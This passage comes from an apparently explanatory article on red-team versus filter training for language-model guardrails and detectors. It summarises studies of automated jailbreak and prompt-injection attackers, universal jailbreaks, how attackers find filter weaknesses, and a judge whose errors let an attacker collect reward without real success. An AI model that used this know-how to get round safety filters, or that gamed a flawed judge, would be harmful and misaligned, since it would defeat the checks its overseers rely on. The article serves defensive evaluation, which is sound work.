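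A game stops when the average rewards and the miss rate barely change between two successive windows. This is a weak test of whether the two sides have settled. In the three-filter loop, the miss rate is 10% after every patch, so the loop would pass the test while it kept cycling. Tian and Rizoiu reduce this risk by keeping a uniform mixture of each side's versions from the last window rather than only the final one, which helps if the window covers whole cycles.

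They then freeze the ten attackers and rank them by how often the ten detectors miss them. A new detector trains on the easiest attacker first, and harder ones join once its miss rate and false-alarm rate are low enough or a time limit expires. If the detector currently misses attacker k at a rate of mₖ, it trains on that attacker with a probability proportional to

exp(λmₖ)

With λ = 0, the attackers in use have equal weight. When λ is large, the detector trains almost entirely on the attacker it misses most, which approximates training on the worst-case loss over the pool. The attackers are stationary, but their weights change as the detector learns.

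Against adaptive attackers, this detector missed 15% of accounts, compared with 43% for a detector trained only on real campaigns. Its false alarm rate was also slightly lower (10% versus 12%), so a stricter threshold can't explain the improvement. However, this test used new behaviour from the same attackers the detector had trained against.

### New attackers against frozen detectors

For a harder test, Tian and Rizoiu froze four detectors and trained fresh attackers to evade each one. The fresh attackers began from the same three starting points and had 100 training iterations, with five runs for each combination. Their final miss rates were:

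| Frozen detector | Imitation start | Engagement start | Evasion start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on real campaigns only | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Trained in games with evasion-start attackers | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Trained on the pool in random order | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Trained on the pool from easy to hard | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

The worst cases are therefore 0.81, 0.64, 0.37 and 0.23. The second detector did best against attackers from the starting point it had trained on and missed twice as many from the imitation start. Its training had included past versions of its opponents, but this did not prepare it for a different kind of attacker. The varied pool reduced the worst case much more.

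The training order also made a large difference. On real accounts from countries absent from the training data, the detector's average F1 score was 0.81 when it saw the easiest attackers first, 0.74 when the order was random, and 0.67 when it saw the hardest first. Detectors trained against only one kind of attacker scored 0.64 to 0.67, so training against the pool had no clear benefit when the hardest attackers came first. A detector that starts with random weights may learn little from attackers that look almost the same as ordinary users.

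This is the best evidence in these experiments that pool training can produce a filter that resists new attackers. However, these attackers had new weights but used the same three controls and starting points as those in the pool. An operator who changed the wording of posts or coordinated many accounts could find weaknesses that this test would not reveal.

The exact miss rates may also be unreliable. Fresh attackers from the imitation start pushed the random-order detector's miss rate above 50% after about 72 iterations on the data Tian and Rizoiu used to monitor the attacks, but the rate for the same pairing was 37% on the final evaluation data. The ranking of the detectors is therefore more trustworthy than any single rate. The attackers might also have improved with more than 100 iterations.

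### How a pool fills with near-copies

Reinforcement learning tends to make attackers repetitive, as it did in the experiment by Bullwinkel and colleagues, and this limits how varied a pool of saved attackers can be. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced the effect with other models in three separate runs.

Each round consists of two attacker updates followed by one defender update. Before each of its updates, the attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful goals, earning 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. To measure variety, Tava converts each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computes the average distance between attacks for the same goal.

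After 12 rounds, the attackers in the three runs retained 61% to 63% of their original variety. Near-duplicates rose from at most 4.5% of attacks to between 13% and 21%. Hypothetical or fictional framings made up 14% of successful attacks in the first three updates and 63% in the last three. The attackers' first attempt against the original defender succeeded on at most 4% of goals before training and on 58% to 85% afterwards.

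Variety fell partly because the attacks became longer, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the attackers retained 68% to 72% of their variety. The statistical intervals are somewhat optimistic because Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results.

A team that saved all 24 versions of such an attacker would have a large but not very varied pool. Most of the later versions would rely on the same framing, and weighting all versions equally would multiply that framing's influence on the blue team's training.

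An invented example shows how rewarding only success can cause this. Suppose attack family A succeeds 50% of the time and family B 40% of the time, and each update scales how often the attacker uses each family in proportion to that family's success rate. The ratio of A to B then grows by a factor of 1.25 per update. If the attacker starts with equal shares, A makes up 94% of its attacks after 12 updates. The reward includes no bonus for having a second way to succeed, so training does not preserve B.

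In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) looked for the cause of the decline in attack diversity and found a similar pattern. From the first update onwards, successful attacks were less varied than attacks as a whole. Attacks that resembled earlier successes also succeeded 10 to 15 points more often than those that resembled earlier failures. The size of the attacker's updates explained little of the decline.

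Updating the defender slowed the narrowing but didn't prevent it. After 12 attacker updates, the attacker retained 89% of its variety when the defender was also learning, but only 50% when the defender stayed frozen. In the invented example, a patch against A would remove A's advantage and give the attacker a reason to return to B. Each condition was run only once, but all three runs in the first study retained more than 50% after twice as many updates, so ordinary variation between runs probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

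Freezing the filter for a long window gives the attacker a stationary problem, but the attacker can then settle on a single weakness and keep exploiting it. A red team that wants a varied pool could start several attackers from different points within the window, as Tian and Rizoiu did, instead of saving one attacker repeatedly.

### Many defenders instead of one

Another remedy is to train the attacker against several defenders with different weaknesses. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. It can test an attack on a chosen defender, read the result and revise the attack before submitting it. The attacker earns a reward when an attack succeeds, and the defenders earn one when they resist it and finish their assigned task.

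In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues found that a population of defenders, especially ones robust to different types of attack, encouraged the attacker to look for each defender's particular weaknesses. In one demonstration, the attacker trained against nine frozen defenders, and attacks that worked against one often failed against the other eight.

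These nine defenders were frozen, like the single defender that made Tava's attacker narrow faster. Variety among the defenders may therefore matter more than whether they keep learning. If attack family A works best against one defender and family B against another, an attacker trained to beat both is rewarded for keeping both families. A red team could apply this by training its attacker against a pool of saved filters that make different mistakes.

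In the GPT-Red experiments, when the attacker and defenders trained together, later attackers were better than earlier ones against nearly all saved defenders, old and new. When only the attacker learned, it improved mainly against the defender it was training on. In FORK, later attackers were not clearly better, since different attackers were the strongest against different guardrails. The difference may come from the amount of training. FORK's attacker learned through four updates to a set of written instructions, whereas GPT-Red used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of one of OpenAI's main models, which is more than all but a few other red teams could obtain.

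These results may not apply to separate classifiers that block requests, because the defenders are language models that have to ignore malicious instructions and carry on with their work. OpenAI also built both the attacker and the defenders, and the results come from its own tests. Wallace and colleagues describe what they observed when comparing one defender with many, but give no attack rates.

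They also used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, one of OpenAI's production models. In a later exercise, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded, a lower rate than for any earlier model they tested. But GPT-Red was not a new attacker for GPT-5.6, because it had supplied some of the training attacks. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human-written attacks from a 2025 competition, apart from one that the automatic grader had marked wrongly. Those attacks were independent of GPT-Red, but they were fixed texts that could not adapt to the new model.

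### Paying the attacker for variety

A red team can also reward variety directly. In Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, an attacker language model rewrites harmful requests and labels each rewrite with one of 12 categories of harm and one of 10 styles of attack. This gives 120 possible combinations. The attacker earns a bonus for using rare ones:

bonus = (increase in entropy from this attack) / (largest increase that any combination would give)

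Entropy measures how evenly the stored attacks are spread over the 120 combinations. An attack with the rarest combination gets the full bonus of 1, and an attack that makes the spread less even gets nothing. Without the division, the bonus would shrink as the archive grew, because one more attack hardly changes the entropy of a large one. Failed attacks get half the bonus, so the attacker has some reason to explore styles that don't work yet.

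Yu and colleagues compared the result with MAGIC, the earlier method that trains an attacker and a defender with separate weights. They tested both attackers on four language models that neither had trained against:

| Attacker | Success on four unseen models | Success on MAGIC's defender |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.5% | 10.5% |
| MAGIC, step 150 | 43.9% | 7.7% |
| MAGIC, step 300 | 14.3% | 3.8% |
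| DACE, step 150 | 63.5% | 15.0% |
| DACE, step 300 | 67.7% | 16.3% |

By step 300, MAGIC's attacker was much weaker than the untrained model. A blue team that tested MAGIC's defender only against MAGIC's own attacker would have seen attack success fall by half and might have credited the defender. The DACE attacker, which MAGIC's defender had never trained against, succeeded four times as often.

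The bonus made the attacker try more of the 120 combinations, but did not spread its attacks much more evenly over them. In the last 15 training steps, DACE used 88% of the combinations and MAGIC 46%. But the entropy of DACE's attacks matched that of an even spread over about 32 combinations, compared with 29 for MAGIC. The comparison is imperfect because DACE's attacker labelled its own attacks, while Yu and colleagues had to label MAGIC's afterwards.

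DACE's archive of past successful attacks was as varied, measured by entropy, as an even spread over about 74 combinations. It was much more varied than the current attacker's output, which is a good reason to train on both.

### Deciding which old attacks to replay

DACE trains its defender on a mixture of new attacks and old ones from an archive that stores each attack separately with its own weight.

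For each attack, Yu and colleagues keep a count s of successes and a count f of failures. A new entry starts at s = 1 and f = 0. The estimated chance that the attack would succeed against the current defender is

(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

At the start of each round, both counts shrink by 10%, because old results are weaker evidence about the current defender. The method then draws a random value for each attack from a probability distribution around its estimate, and replays the attacks with the highest values. Attacks with few recent trials have wide distributions, so they sometimes get another test even if their estimates are low. Ranking by raw success rate would place an attack that succeeded in its only trial above one that succeeded in nine out of ten, although the evidence for the first is much weaker.

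The method deletes an attack when its estimate is below 0.45 and its counts add up to more than 2. Suppose each replay counts as one trial and the defender blocks a new attack in each of the next two rounds. The estimate falls from 0.67 to 0.49 and then to 0.38, and the method deletes the attack. Deleting attacks saves space and directs training towards current weaknesses. But it also removes attacks that the defender has only recently learned to block, and a later update could make the defender vulnerable to them again. A blue team could keep the deleted attacks in a separate test set and try them on each new filter before deploying it.

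### A measure of forgetting, and its blind spot

Yu and colleagues also define a measure of forgetting. Take all the attacks x that succeeded against the defender at an earlier time t₀, and write ASRₜ(x) for the chance that attack x succeeds at time t. Then

F(t₀, t) = average of [ASRₜ(x) − ASRₜ₀(x)]

The defender has forgotten something if F is above a chosen tolerance. This test can work for a language model, which may refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next. It doesn't work for a classifier with a fixed threshold, which always gives the same verdict on the same item. Every attack that got through at t₀ already had a success rate of 100%, so the rate can't rise and F can never be positive.

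In the three-filter loop, an item from attack A2 gets through F1, F2 blocks it, and it gets through again when the blue team returns to F1. The filter has forgotten how to block the item, but F is −1 after the patch and 0 after the return. To detect this, the blue team should take the attacks that the filter blocked at t₀ and measure how many get through later.

Yu and colleagues' cross-play results are more informative than F. Attackers from earlier rounds succeeded against each defender at most 1.88% of the time, while attackers from the defender's own round succeeded 1.56% to 3.44% of the time. This is good evidence that the defenders still resisted earlier attackers, although those attackers may have been easy to resist from the beginning. The defenders also trained on more varied new attacks, so we can't attribute the result to the replay pool alone.

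DACE trains only on single-message attacks, and its protection was much weaker against attacks of a different form. When an outside attacker could spread a request over several messages and try ten strategies per goal, it succeeded on 79.1% of goals, compared with 94.9% before training and 85.4% against MAGIC's defender. The grid of 120 combinations covers only the types of attack that its designers thought to include.

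### How much of the benefit comes from the pool

Of these experiments, only the FORK ablation isolates the effect of how the team chooses opponents from the same line of attackers. The difference was about five points, with one training run per version. Tian and Rizoiu found much larger differences over five runs, but their pool also added attackers with new starting points and new goals. DACE changed the attacker's reward and the defender's training data at the same time.

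The evidence for using varied opponents is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular way of weighting them. Man and colleagues compared equilibrium weights with using only the latest opponent, but not with equal weights. Tian and Rizoiu obtained the lowest miss rates against fresh attackers without computing an equilibrium. A blue team with limited time would probably gain more from adding a new kind of attacker than from refining the weights on the ones it already has.

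It is also unclear how FORK would perform against an attacker trained specifically to defeat it. Its test attacker was not trained against the frozen guardrail, and Man and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker trained this way might find other failures. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiment, the random-order detector had trained on the whole pool, yet 100 iterations of such attacker training raised its miss rate from 22% to 37% against attackers from the imitation start.

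## How to tell progress from cycling

After each update, a blue team usually tests the new filter against the red team's latest attacker. A low miss rate shows that the update worked, but not whether the filter is better than it was ten rounds ago.

### Two histories with the same test results

Suppose a blue team has saved four successive filters, and the red team has saved the attacker it trained against each of the first three. A cross-play matrix gives the miss rate of every saved filter against every saved attacker. In the three-filter loop, where each patch reopens an older hole, it looks like this:

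| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Filter 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Filter 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Filter 4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

After each patch, the new filter misses 10% of the attacks in its test: filter 2 against attacker 1, filter 3 against attacker 2, and filter 4 against attacker 3. Yet every filter misses half of the attacks on average and 90% in the worst case, and filter 4 is the same as filter 1.

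Here is a second invented history:

| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Filter 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.9 |
| Filter 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.9 |
| Filter 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.1 |

The latest results are again 0.9 after every red-team search and 0.1 after every patch. But these filters still block the attackers that earlier filters learned to block, so the blue team is making progress. A team that recorded only the latest result could not tell the two histories apart.

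Even the second table doesn't show that filter 4 is robust, because a fourth attacker might get through it 90% of the time. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) distinguishes historical progress, which is improvement against earlier opponents, from global progress, which also covers later ones. Filter 4 has made historical progress. To test for global progress before later attackers exist, the blue team can use attackers from a separate run of the same contest as a validation set.

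Raj and Deb recommend scoring each attacker against the whole population of defenders instead of only the best one. This is better than using the latest opponent, but an average over the population can still mislead. In the loop, all the filters get the same average, which hides each one's weakness. Counting wins has a similar problem. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) gives the example of a strategy that defeats 499 of 500 opponents and ranks above one that defeats 498, even if the first loses to the second directly. The worst result in each row should therefore appear next to the average.

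### Signs of cycling, forgetting and a plateau

Forgetting shows up in a column, where the attacker stays the same and the filters change. If the miss rate falls and later rises again, a newer filter has lost some of its predecessor's protection. Cycling is repeated forgetting: the miss rate rises in several columns in turn, and later rows resemble earlier ones. The table has to cover more than one full cycle to show this. The loop table, for example, would contain no repeated row if it included only its first three filters.

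Results can plateau from round to round because the filter has reached its limit, because the red team has stopped improving, or because both sides are improving at the same pace. *Peer Pressure* gives an example of the last case, with attackers that hide flaws in software changes and defenders that review the changes. The attackers' success rate against the current defenders stayed near 14% throughout training, but against the defenders' starting version it rose from 19% to 37%. The defenders' balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of flawed changes caught and the share of clean changes passed, rose from 62% to 89% against the attackers' starting version. In FORK, by contrast, Man and colleagues found a plateau in which the later attackers had improved little.

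A simple model helps to separate general strength from specialisation. It predicts the miss rate of filter i against attacker j as

μ + aᵢ + bⱼ

where μ is the overall average, aᵢ measures how weak the filter is in general and bⱼ how strong the attacker is. Whatever the model can't explain is interaction, meaning that particular attackers do unusually well against particular filters. Over one full cycle of the loop, every row and column averages 0.5, so all the variation is interaction. In the second table, the row and column averages explain 72% of it.

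Interaction alone doesn't establish cycling, since it makes up the other 28% of the variation in a table with no cycle. In *Peer Pressure*, the interaction variance was six times what chance would produce with 120 attempts per cell, and there were also large differences in general strength. The paper treats this only as a hint of specialisation, because rates close to zero can create interaction by themselves. It also rejects the alternative of counting pairs of saved versions where each does better than the other against some opponent, because measurement noise alone made about 14 of 15 pairs look that way.

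The same method also trained a guard that screens prompts for a language model. The final attacker succeeded 38.2% of the time against the guard saved a quarter of the way through training, 31.5% against the one saved halfway, and 9.3% against the final one. Attackers saved at the same two earlier points succeeded 5.1% and 6.4% of the time against the final guard. *Peer Pressure* concludes that the guard did not forget older tactics. The older attackers did do worse than the newest one against the final guard, but testing for forgetting also requires the earlier guards' results against those older attackers. If the halfway guard had held the earliest attacker to 3%, for example, then 5.1% would mean the final guard had become slightly worse at stopping it.

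### Training fresh attackers against a frozen filter

To estimate exploitability, the blue team has to freeze the filter and train new attackers against it, as Tian and Rizoiu did with their detector of influence operations. Nobody knows the equilibrium value of a real contest, so the team reports the miss rate against the strongest attacker it can train. Leaving out the equilibrium value doesn't change the ranking of filters, because it is the same for every filter.

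The procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze the filter's weights, rules and threshold.
2. Train fresh attackers from several different starting points, each with the same stated budget of attempts.
3. Test every attacker on harmful goals it did not train on.
4. Test the most successful attacker again on new goals, and report that result as a lower bound on the worst-case miss rate.

Freezing the target gives the new attacker a stationary problem. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained an opponent against a frozen version of Solly, an agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker, and found that a compact neural network was sufficient for the opponent. As with any search for attacks, the result is only a lower bound on how exploitable the target is, because the search may miss stronger attacks.

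Using several attackers tightens the bound. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trained three kinds of learner against each frozen policy and reported the maximum. It also checked that the last 50 of 200 training iterations changed the results by less than 1%. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) tested agents that play the board game Diplomacy and reported two results for each, one against an opponent built by a standard recipe and one against the best opponent found. A blue team could use the standard attacker to compare filters fairly and the best attacker found to bound the worst case.

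Agreement among attackers is reassuring only if they could have reached different results. Timbers and colleagues tested their method on small games with known answers before using it on large ones. A blue team could similarly plant a hole in a copy of the filter and check whether its fresh attackers find it within their budget.

Sometimes training against the real system takes too much time or compute. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) trained an imitation of its agent that needed less compute and attacked that instead. The attacker scored at least 42% against the imitation, which the paper treats as a likely upper bound on what a similar attacker would score against the original. That assumption would be risky for a filter, since the original may have weaknesses that the imitation lacks. The red team should replay its attacks on the real filter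 and count only those that get through.

The retest in step 4 matters because the highest of several noisy success rates is usually an overestimate. Suppose ten attackers each have a true success rate of 5%, and the team tests each with 100 independent attacks. The highest of the ten measured rates will be about 8.6% on average. If the team reported that figure without a retest, it would not be a valid lower bound.

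### Twenty rounds of eavesdropping

In *No Convergence in Learned Eavesdropping–Detection Dynamics for BB84 Quantum Key Distribution*, Bagunu (2026) trained a fresh attacker in every round of a contest from quantum cryptography. The BB84 protocol lets two people create a secret key by sending quantum signals. An eavesdropper who measures the signals disturbs some of them, which raises the error rate the two people observe. They normally abort when the error rate reaches about 11%.

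In the experiment, the attacker learned when to intercept signals without causing too many errors. The detector learned to choose an abort threshold between 8% and 12%, much as a safety classifier's owner might adjust its threshold. In each round, Bagunu froze the attacker while the detector trained, then froze the detector and trained a new attacker from scratch for 10,000 episodes. The main measure was how often the detector caught this new attacker.

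Bagunu summarised each series of rounds in two ways:

- A run counted as settled if the detection rate over its last three rounds had a standard deviation below 5 percentage points.
- The swing amplitude was the standard deviation of the detection rate, calculated separately for the first and second halves of the run. If the contest were converging, the second figure should be smaller.

The first experiments lasted five rounds. All five runs that used one learning method and a channel with a 1% background error rate counted as settled. Bagunu then ran the same setting for 20 rounds, and the swing amplitude was 13.4 points in the first half and 15.8 in the second. Detection was near zero in most rounds, with occasional short surges, so three quiet rounds at the end of a short run were weak evidence of settling. Five rounds were also too few to tell slow convergence from no convergence. With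 a 3% background error rate, the swings averaged about 24 points in both halves of the 20-round runs.

In a control experiment, Bagunu froze the final detector in each of five settings and trained five new attackers against it. Detection rates still had standard deviations of 8 to 39 points, so much of the swing between rounds could come from luck in training the attacker. Detector training also varied. When Bagunu retrained detectors against a single frozen attacker, they disagreed on 19% to 60% of borderline decisions, compared with the 18% to 39% that changed between rounds of the contest.

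The order of the results is evidence that the two sides were reacting to each other. At the 3% error rate, good rounds for the detector tended to precede worse ones. The lag-one autocorrelation, which measures whether high values tend to precede high or low ones, averaged between −0.27 and −0.33, more than two standard errors below the −0.05 expected from independent results. At 1%, the results looked like independent noise.

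Bagunu attributes the reversals to an advantage for whichever side adapts last, and argues that a more capable detector would probably not settle either, but the experiments tested only a detector with one adjustable threshold. In the filter game, adding the compromise filter F4 removes the cycle for a blue team that keeps running totals, so better options can sometimes prevent cycling.

Like Tian and Rizoiu's stopping test, the settling rule can miss cycling. It would count the three-filter loop as settled, because fresh attackers succeed equally often in every round. The blue team therefore also needs to check how many of the filter's decisions on a fixed set of items change between rounds.

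At the highest background error rate, 5%, the learned detectors caught 92.5% of fresh attackers on average, but the ordinary 11% threshold had already caught between 91.7% and 97.3%. Without that comparison, the result would look like a success for training, so a cross-play matrix should always include the filter from before the first round.

### Six windows that resemble an arms race

A short series can also create the impression of adaptation where there may be none. In a smaller experiment in *Peer Pressure*, the attacker and the reviewer learned only by editing written lists of skills, without changing their weights. Over 36 rounds, the attacker submitted 20 software changes with a real flaw, and the reviewer missed nine of them. In windows of six rounds, the results were:

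| Rounds | Flawed changes | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 7–12 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 13–18 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 19–24 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 25–30 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 31–36 | 3 | 0 | 0.00 |

A constant miss rate of 0.45 could produce the pattern in this table, where the reviewer seems to improve, then the attacker to find a way round, and finally the reviewer to win. At that rate, the reviewer would catch all three flaws in the last window 17% of the time, and the attacker would win at least three out of four in the third window 24% of the time. When the researchers grouped the rounds into three blocks of twelve, simulations with a constant rate produced at least as large a spread 28% of the time.

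The data don't show that the miss rate was constant, either. Comparing ten flawed changes from the first half with ten from the second would usually fail to detect a doubling from 30% to 60%.

Choosing a window after seeing the results makes chance patterns even more convincing. In *Peer Pressure*, the attacker discarded unsuccessful skills in rounds 8 and 10, when the reviewer was doing well, which might suggest a reaction. Because the researchers noticed this window afterwards, the relevant chance is that both events would fall in the same window, whichever it was. If the timing were random, that chance would be 1 in 6, compared with 1 in 36 for a particular window chosen in advance. The paper therefore reports no significance test for the timing.

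### How many attacks a test needs

If attacks are independent and the miss rate is p, the number needed for a margin of error d at 95% confidence is approximately

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For a miss rate of 5% and a margin of 2 percentage points, this gives about 460 attacks. Comparing two filters takes many more. The blue team would need about 1,500 attacks on each filter to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 5% to 3%, although it could need fewer if it used the same attacks on both.

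The formula fails when no attacks get through, because it then gives a margin of zero. The team can instead work out which miss rates would make that result unlikely. If the true miss rate were 5.8%, the classifier would have only a 5% chance of catching all 50 independent attacks. A test with 50 attacks and no misses therefore puts a 95% upper bound of about 6% on the miss rate. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 attacks without a miss.

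In a cross-play matrix of 20 filters and 20 attackers, 460 attacks per cell would add up to 184,000 tests. That may be feasible when the team can replay saved texts, but probably not when each attacker has to search again. A sensible compromise is to use fewer attacks per cell across the whole table and then retest the cells that matter. At 120 attempts per cell, as in *Peer Pressure*, the margin is between 4 and 9 points, depending on the rate. Even with correct margins, about 20 of the 400 cells would fall outside them by chance, so a single cell that suggests forgetting needs a retest before anyone acts on it.

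All these figures assume independence, which red-team attacks rarely have. If the filter blocks one wording of an attack, it will probably block similar wordings too, so each extra one adds less information. For groups of m related attacks whose outcomes have correlation ρ, the effective sample size is approximately

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose 460 attacks consist of 46 ideas with ten wordings each, and outcomes for wordings of the same idea have a correlation of 0.5. The effective sample size is then only 84, and the margin grows from 2 points to about 4.7. If every wording of an idea always had the same outcome, the effective size would be 46. Likewise, 50 blocked versions of one attack are evidence about only that attack and don't justify the 6% bound.

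In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) remove attacks with nearly identical wording before training their attacker. This helps, but two differently worded attacks can still rely on the same idea. When calculating margins, the blue team can resample whole groups of related attacks instead of single attacks. *Peer Pressure* does this for software flaws, keeping all the flaws from one code repository together in each of 10,000 resamples.

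Testing more attacks from the same attacker also can't replace testing more attackers. In the eavesdropping study, 1,000 test episodes gave each attacker's result a standard error of at most 1.6 points. Yet in one setting, the results of five attackers trained against the same detector had a standard deviation of 39 points.

### Keeping the measurement fixed

The blue team should set every saved filter's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate on the same harmless items before it fills in a cross-play matrix. Otherwise, a stricter filter can look like a better one. The harmless set also has to be large enough, since with 1,000 independent items, a false-alarm rate of 1% has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points.

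The eavesdropping study penalised false aborts during training but did not hold their rate fixed. The detector could change only its threshold, so some of the swings may reflect changes in strictness. Man and colleagues provide a partial check for FORK, since agents completed between 81.5% and 85.6% of harmless tasks whichever saved guardrail was in place.

The chosen false-alarm rate should also suit the traffic. One detector in *Peer Pressure* caught 84% of flawed software changes with a false-alarm rate of 10%. If only 1% of changes were flawed, fewer than 8% of its alerts would be correct. Comparing filters at that setting might be a poor guide to which one is best at a usable setting.

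The scorer has to stay fixed too, or a change in the table might come from the scorer rather than the filter. If the team improves its scorer, it should rescore all the saved results.

But a fixed scorer can still be wrong. Liu and colleagues at Commonwealth Bank of Australia trained an attacker against guardrails for financial services. Early manual checks showed that the recorded wins could exceed the real ones. Possible causes included unavailable guardrails, validators that let everything through when they failed, and correct refusals that the judge had misclassified.

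The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, also counted some attacks as successes when the reply broke a different rule from the one targeted, or no rule at all. Liu and colleagues picked out 274 recorded successes whose explanations looked suspicious, and one author confirmed that none had achieved its goal. Because the researchers chose cases that looked wrong, the sample doesn't show how common such errors are. It does show that a fresh attacker trained with this judge could earn rewards without getting anything past the guardrail it was supposed to test.

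Agreement between two scorers does not rule this out. A small model called Laya, trained on the judge's labels, agreed with the judge on 92.3% of test cases, but it may have learned the judge's mistakes. Another model, Jev, rejected 81.4% of the 274 false successes but recognised only 66.5% of the breaks that the judge had recorded in the general test data. Without independent labels, nobody can tell which was right about the rest. A blue team therefore needs a sample of human-checked results that includes both apparent successes and apparent failures.

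The attacks also need checking. Some attackers in this study had to include a particular piece of personal data in a form a detector would miss. If an attacker leaves the data out, the detector is right to pass the text. An older language-model check wrongly accepted 13.5% of attacks that lacked the required data, whereas Jev accepted 2.5%.

Liu and colleagues score empty replies and unreadable judge outputs as failed attacks, exclude them from training, and track them separately. This is safer than rewarding the attacker for a technical fault. But when measuring results, the blue team should report how often such faults occur, because a real attacker could benefit if the filter crashes and the system lets requests through, even though the classifier hasn't misjudged anything.

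Finally, some attackers must have no part in training the filter or in choosing which version to deploy. If a blue team trains 20 filters and deploys the one that does best against a held-out attacker, that attacker's result will tend to overstate the filter's robustness, because the selection favors filters that did well against it partly by chance. The team therefore needs one set of attackers for choosing the filter and another for the final test.

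## When real attackers do not follow the test schedule

A final test with a frozen filter and fresh attackers measures the filter under conditions the testers chose. After release, the attackers, protected model and ordinary users can all change, and some of them change because of the filter.

### What a test holds fixed

A test starts from a list of harmful goals, while real attackers choose their own, and the choice of goals affects the result. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, the AI company Anthropic paid red-teamers to extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Only four reports answered the hardest question in reasonable detail, while more than 30 answered the easiest.

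Real attackers also choose their tools. No attack in the bounty programme got one later Anthropic system to answer all eight target questions in full detail. According to a footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that work on most questions in a domain, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

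The requests a filter has to block can change as the model it protects becomes more capable. *Η Anthropic απέτρεψε απόπειρα χρήσης της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek news report from myportal.gr on Anthropic's misuse review of September 2026, describes one such change. Filters for older models mainly aimed to stop novices from reproducing known biological weapons. Anthropic is less sure of the limits of its current models, so it now restricts a wide range of biology questions that have both harmless and harmful uses. Some requests that earlier rounds labelled harmless may therefore need relabelling.

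Ordinary traffic differs from test traffic too. Anthropic set two of its filter systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In their first week of deployment, the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of real traffic.

The filter may also treat users differently. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three access tiers for security professionals, with fewer blocks at each higher tier. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated cyber operations, with five attempts at each. For users outside the programme, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. For the lowest tier, they blocked 46 at some point. For the middle tier, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. An attacker who took over a verified account would face a much weaker filter than the public does.

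Some traffic may never reach the filter. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports an 11-month gap in filtering. A miss rate measured on the filter can't reveal such a gap.

### When retraining settles although the data react

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) analyse this kind of feedback in *Performative Prediction*. Let D(θ) be the distribution of items that arrive after a team deploys a classifier with parameters θ. In each round, the team deploys the classifier, collects data from D(θ) and refits it to minimise average loss on those data. A classifier is stable if refitting returns the same parameters.

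Whether the rounds settle depends on three numbers:

- The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move when the classifier changes. If the parameters move by a distance r, the distribution moves by at most εr. The distance between two distributions is the average distance that items have to travel to turn one into the other.
- The strong convexity γ is the least curvature that the loss has in θ.
- The smoothness β is the fastest rate at which the gradient of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change.

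Repeated retraining converges to a single stable classifier if ε < γ/β. Moving the classifier's parameters by a distance r shifts the data by at most εr, which changes the gradient of the loss by at most βεr. The loss has curvature of at least γ, so its minimum moves by at most βεr/γ. Each round therefore multiplies the distance to the stable classifier by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1.

The simplest case has one parameter. Suppose that θ is the point on some scale around which the filter expects attacks, and that attackers respond with attacks that average m + kθ. With the loss ½(z − θ)² for an attack at z, the best refit is the average attack, so

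θ(t+1) = m + kθ(t)

Here γ and β both equal 1 and ε is the size of k, so the condition says that k must lie between −1 and 1. With m = 1 and a start at zero, the filter moves as follows:

| Round | k = 0.5 | k = 1.2 | k = −1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 5.37 | −0.49 |

With k = 0.5, the filter halves its distance to 2 in every round. With k = 1.2, the attackers move further than the filter did, and both keep moving along the scale without limit. A stable point exists at −5, but retraining moves the filter away from it. With k = −1.2, the attackers move in the opposite direction to the filter, and the filter's swings get wider each round.

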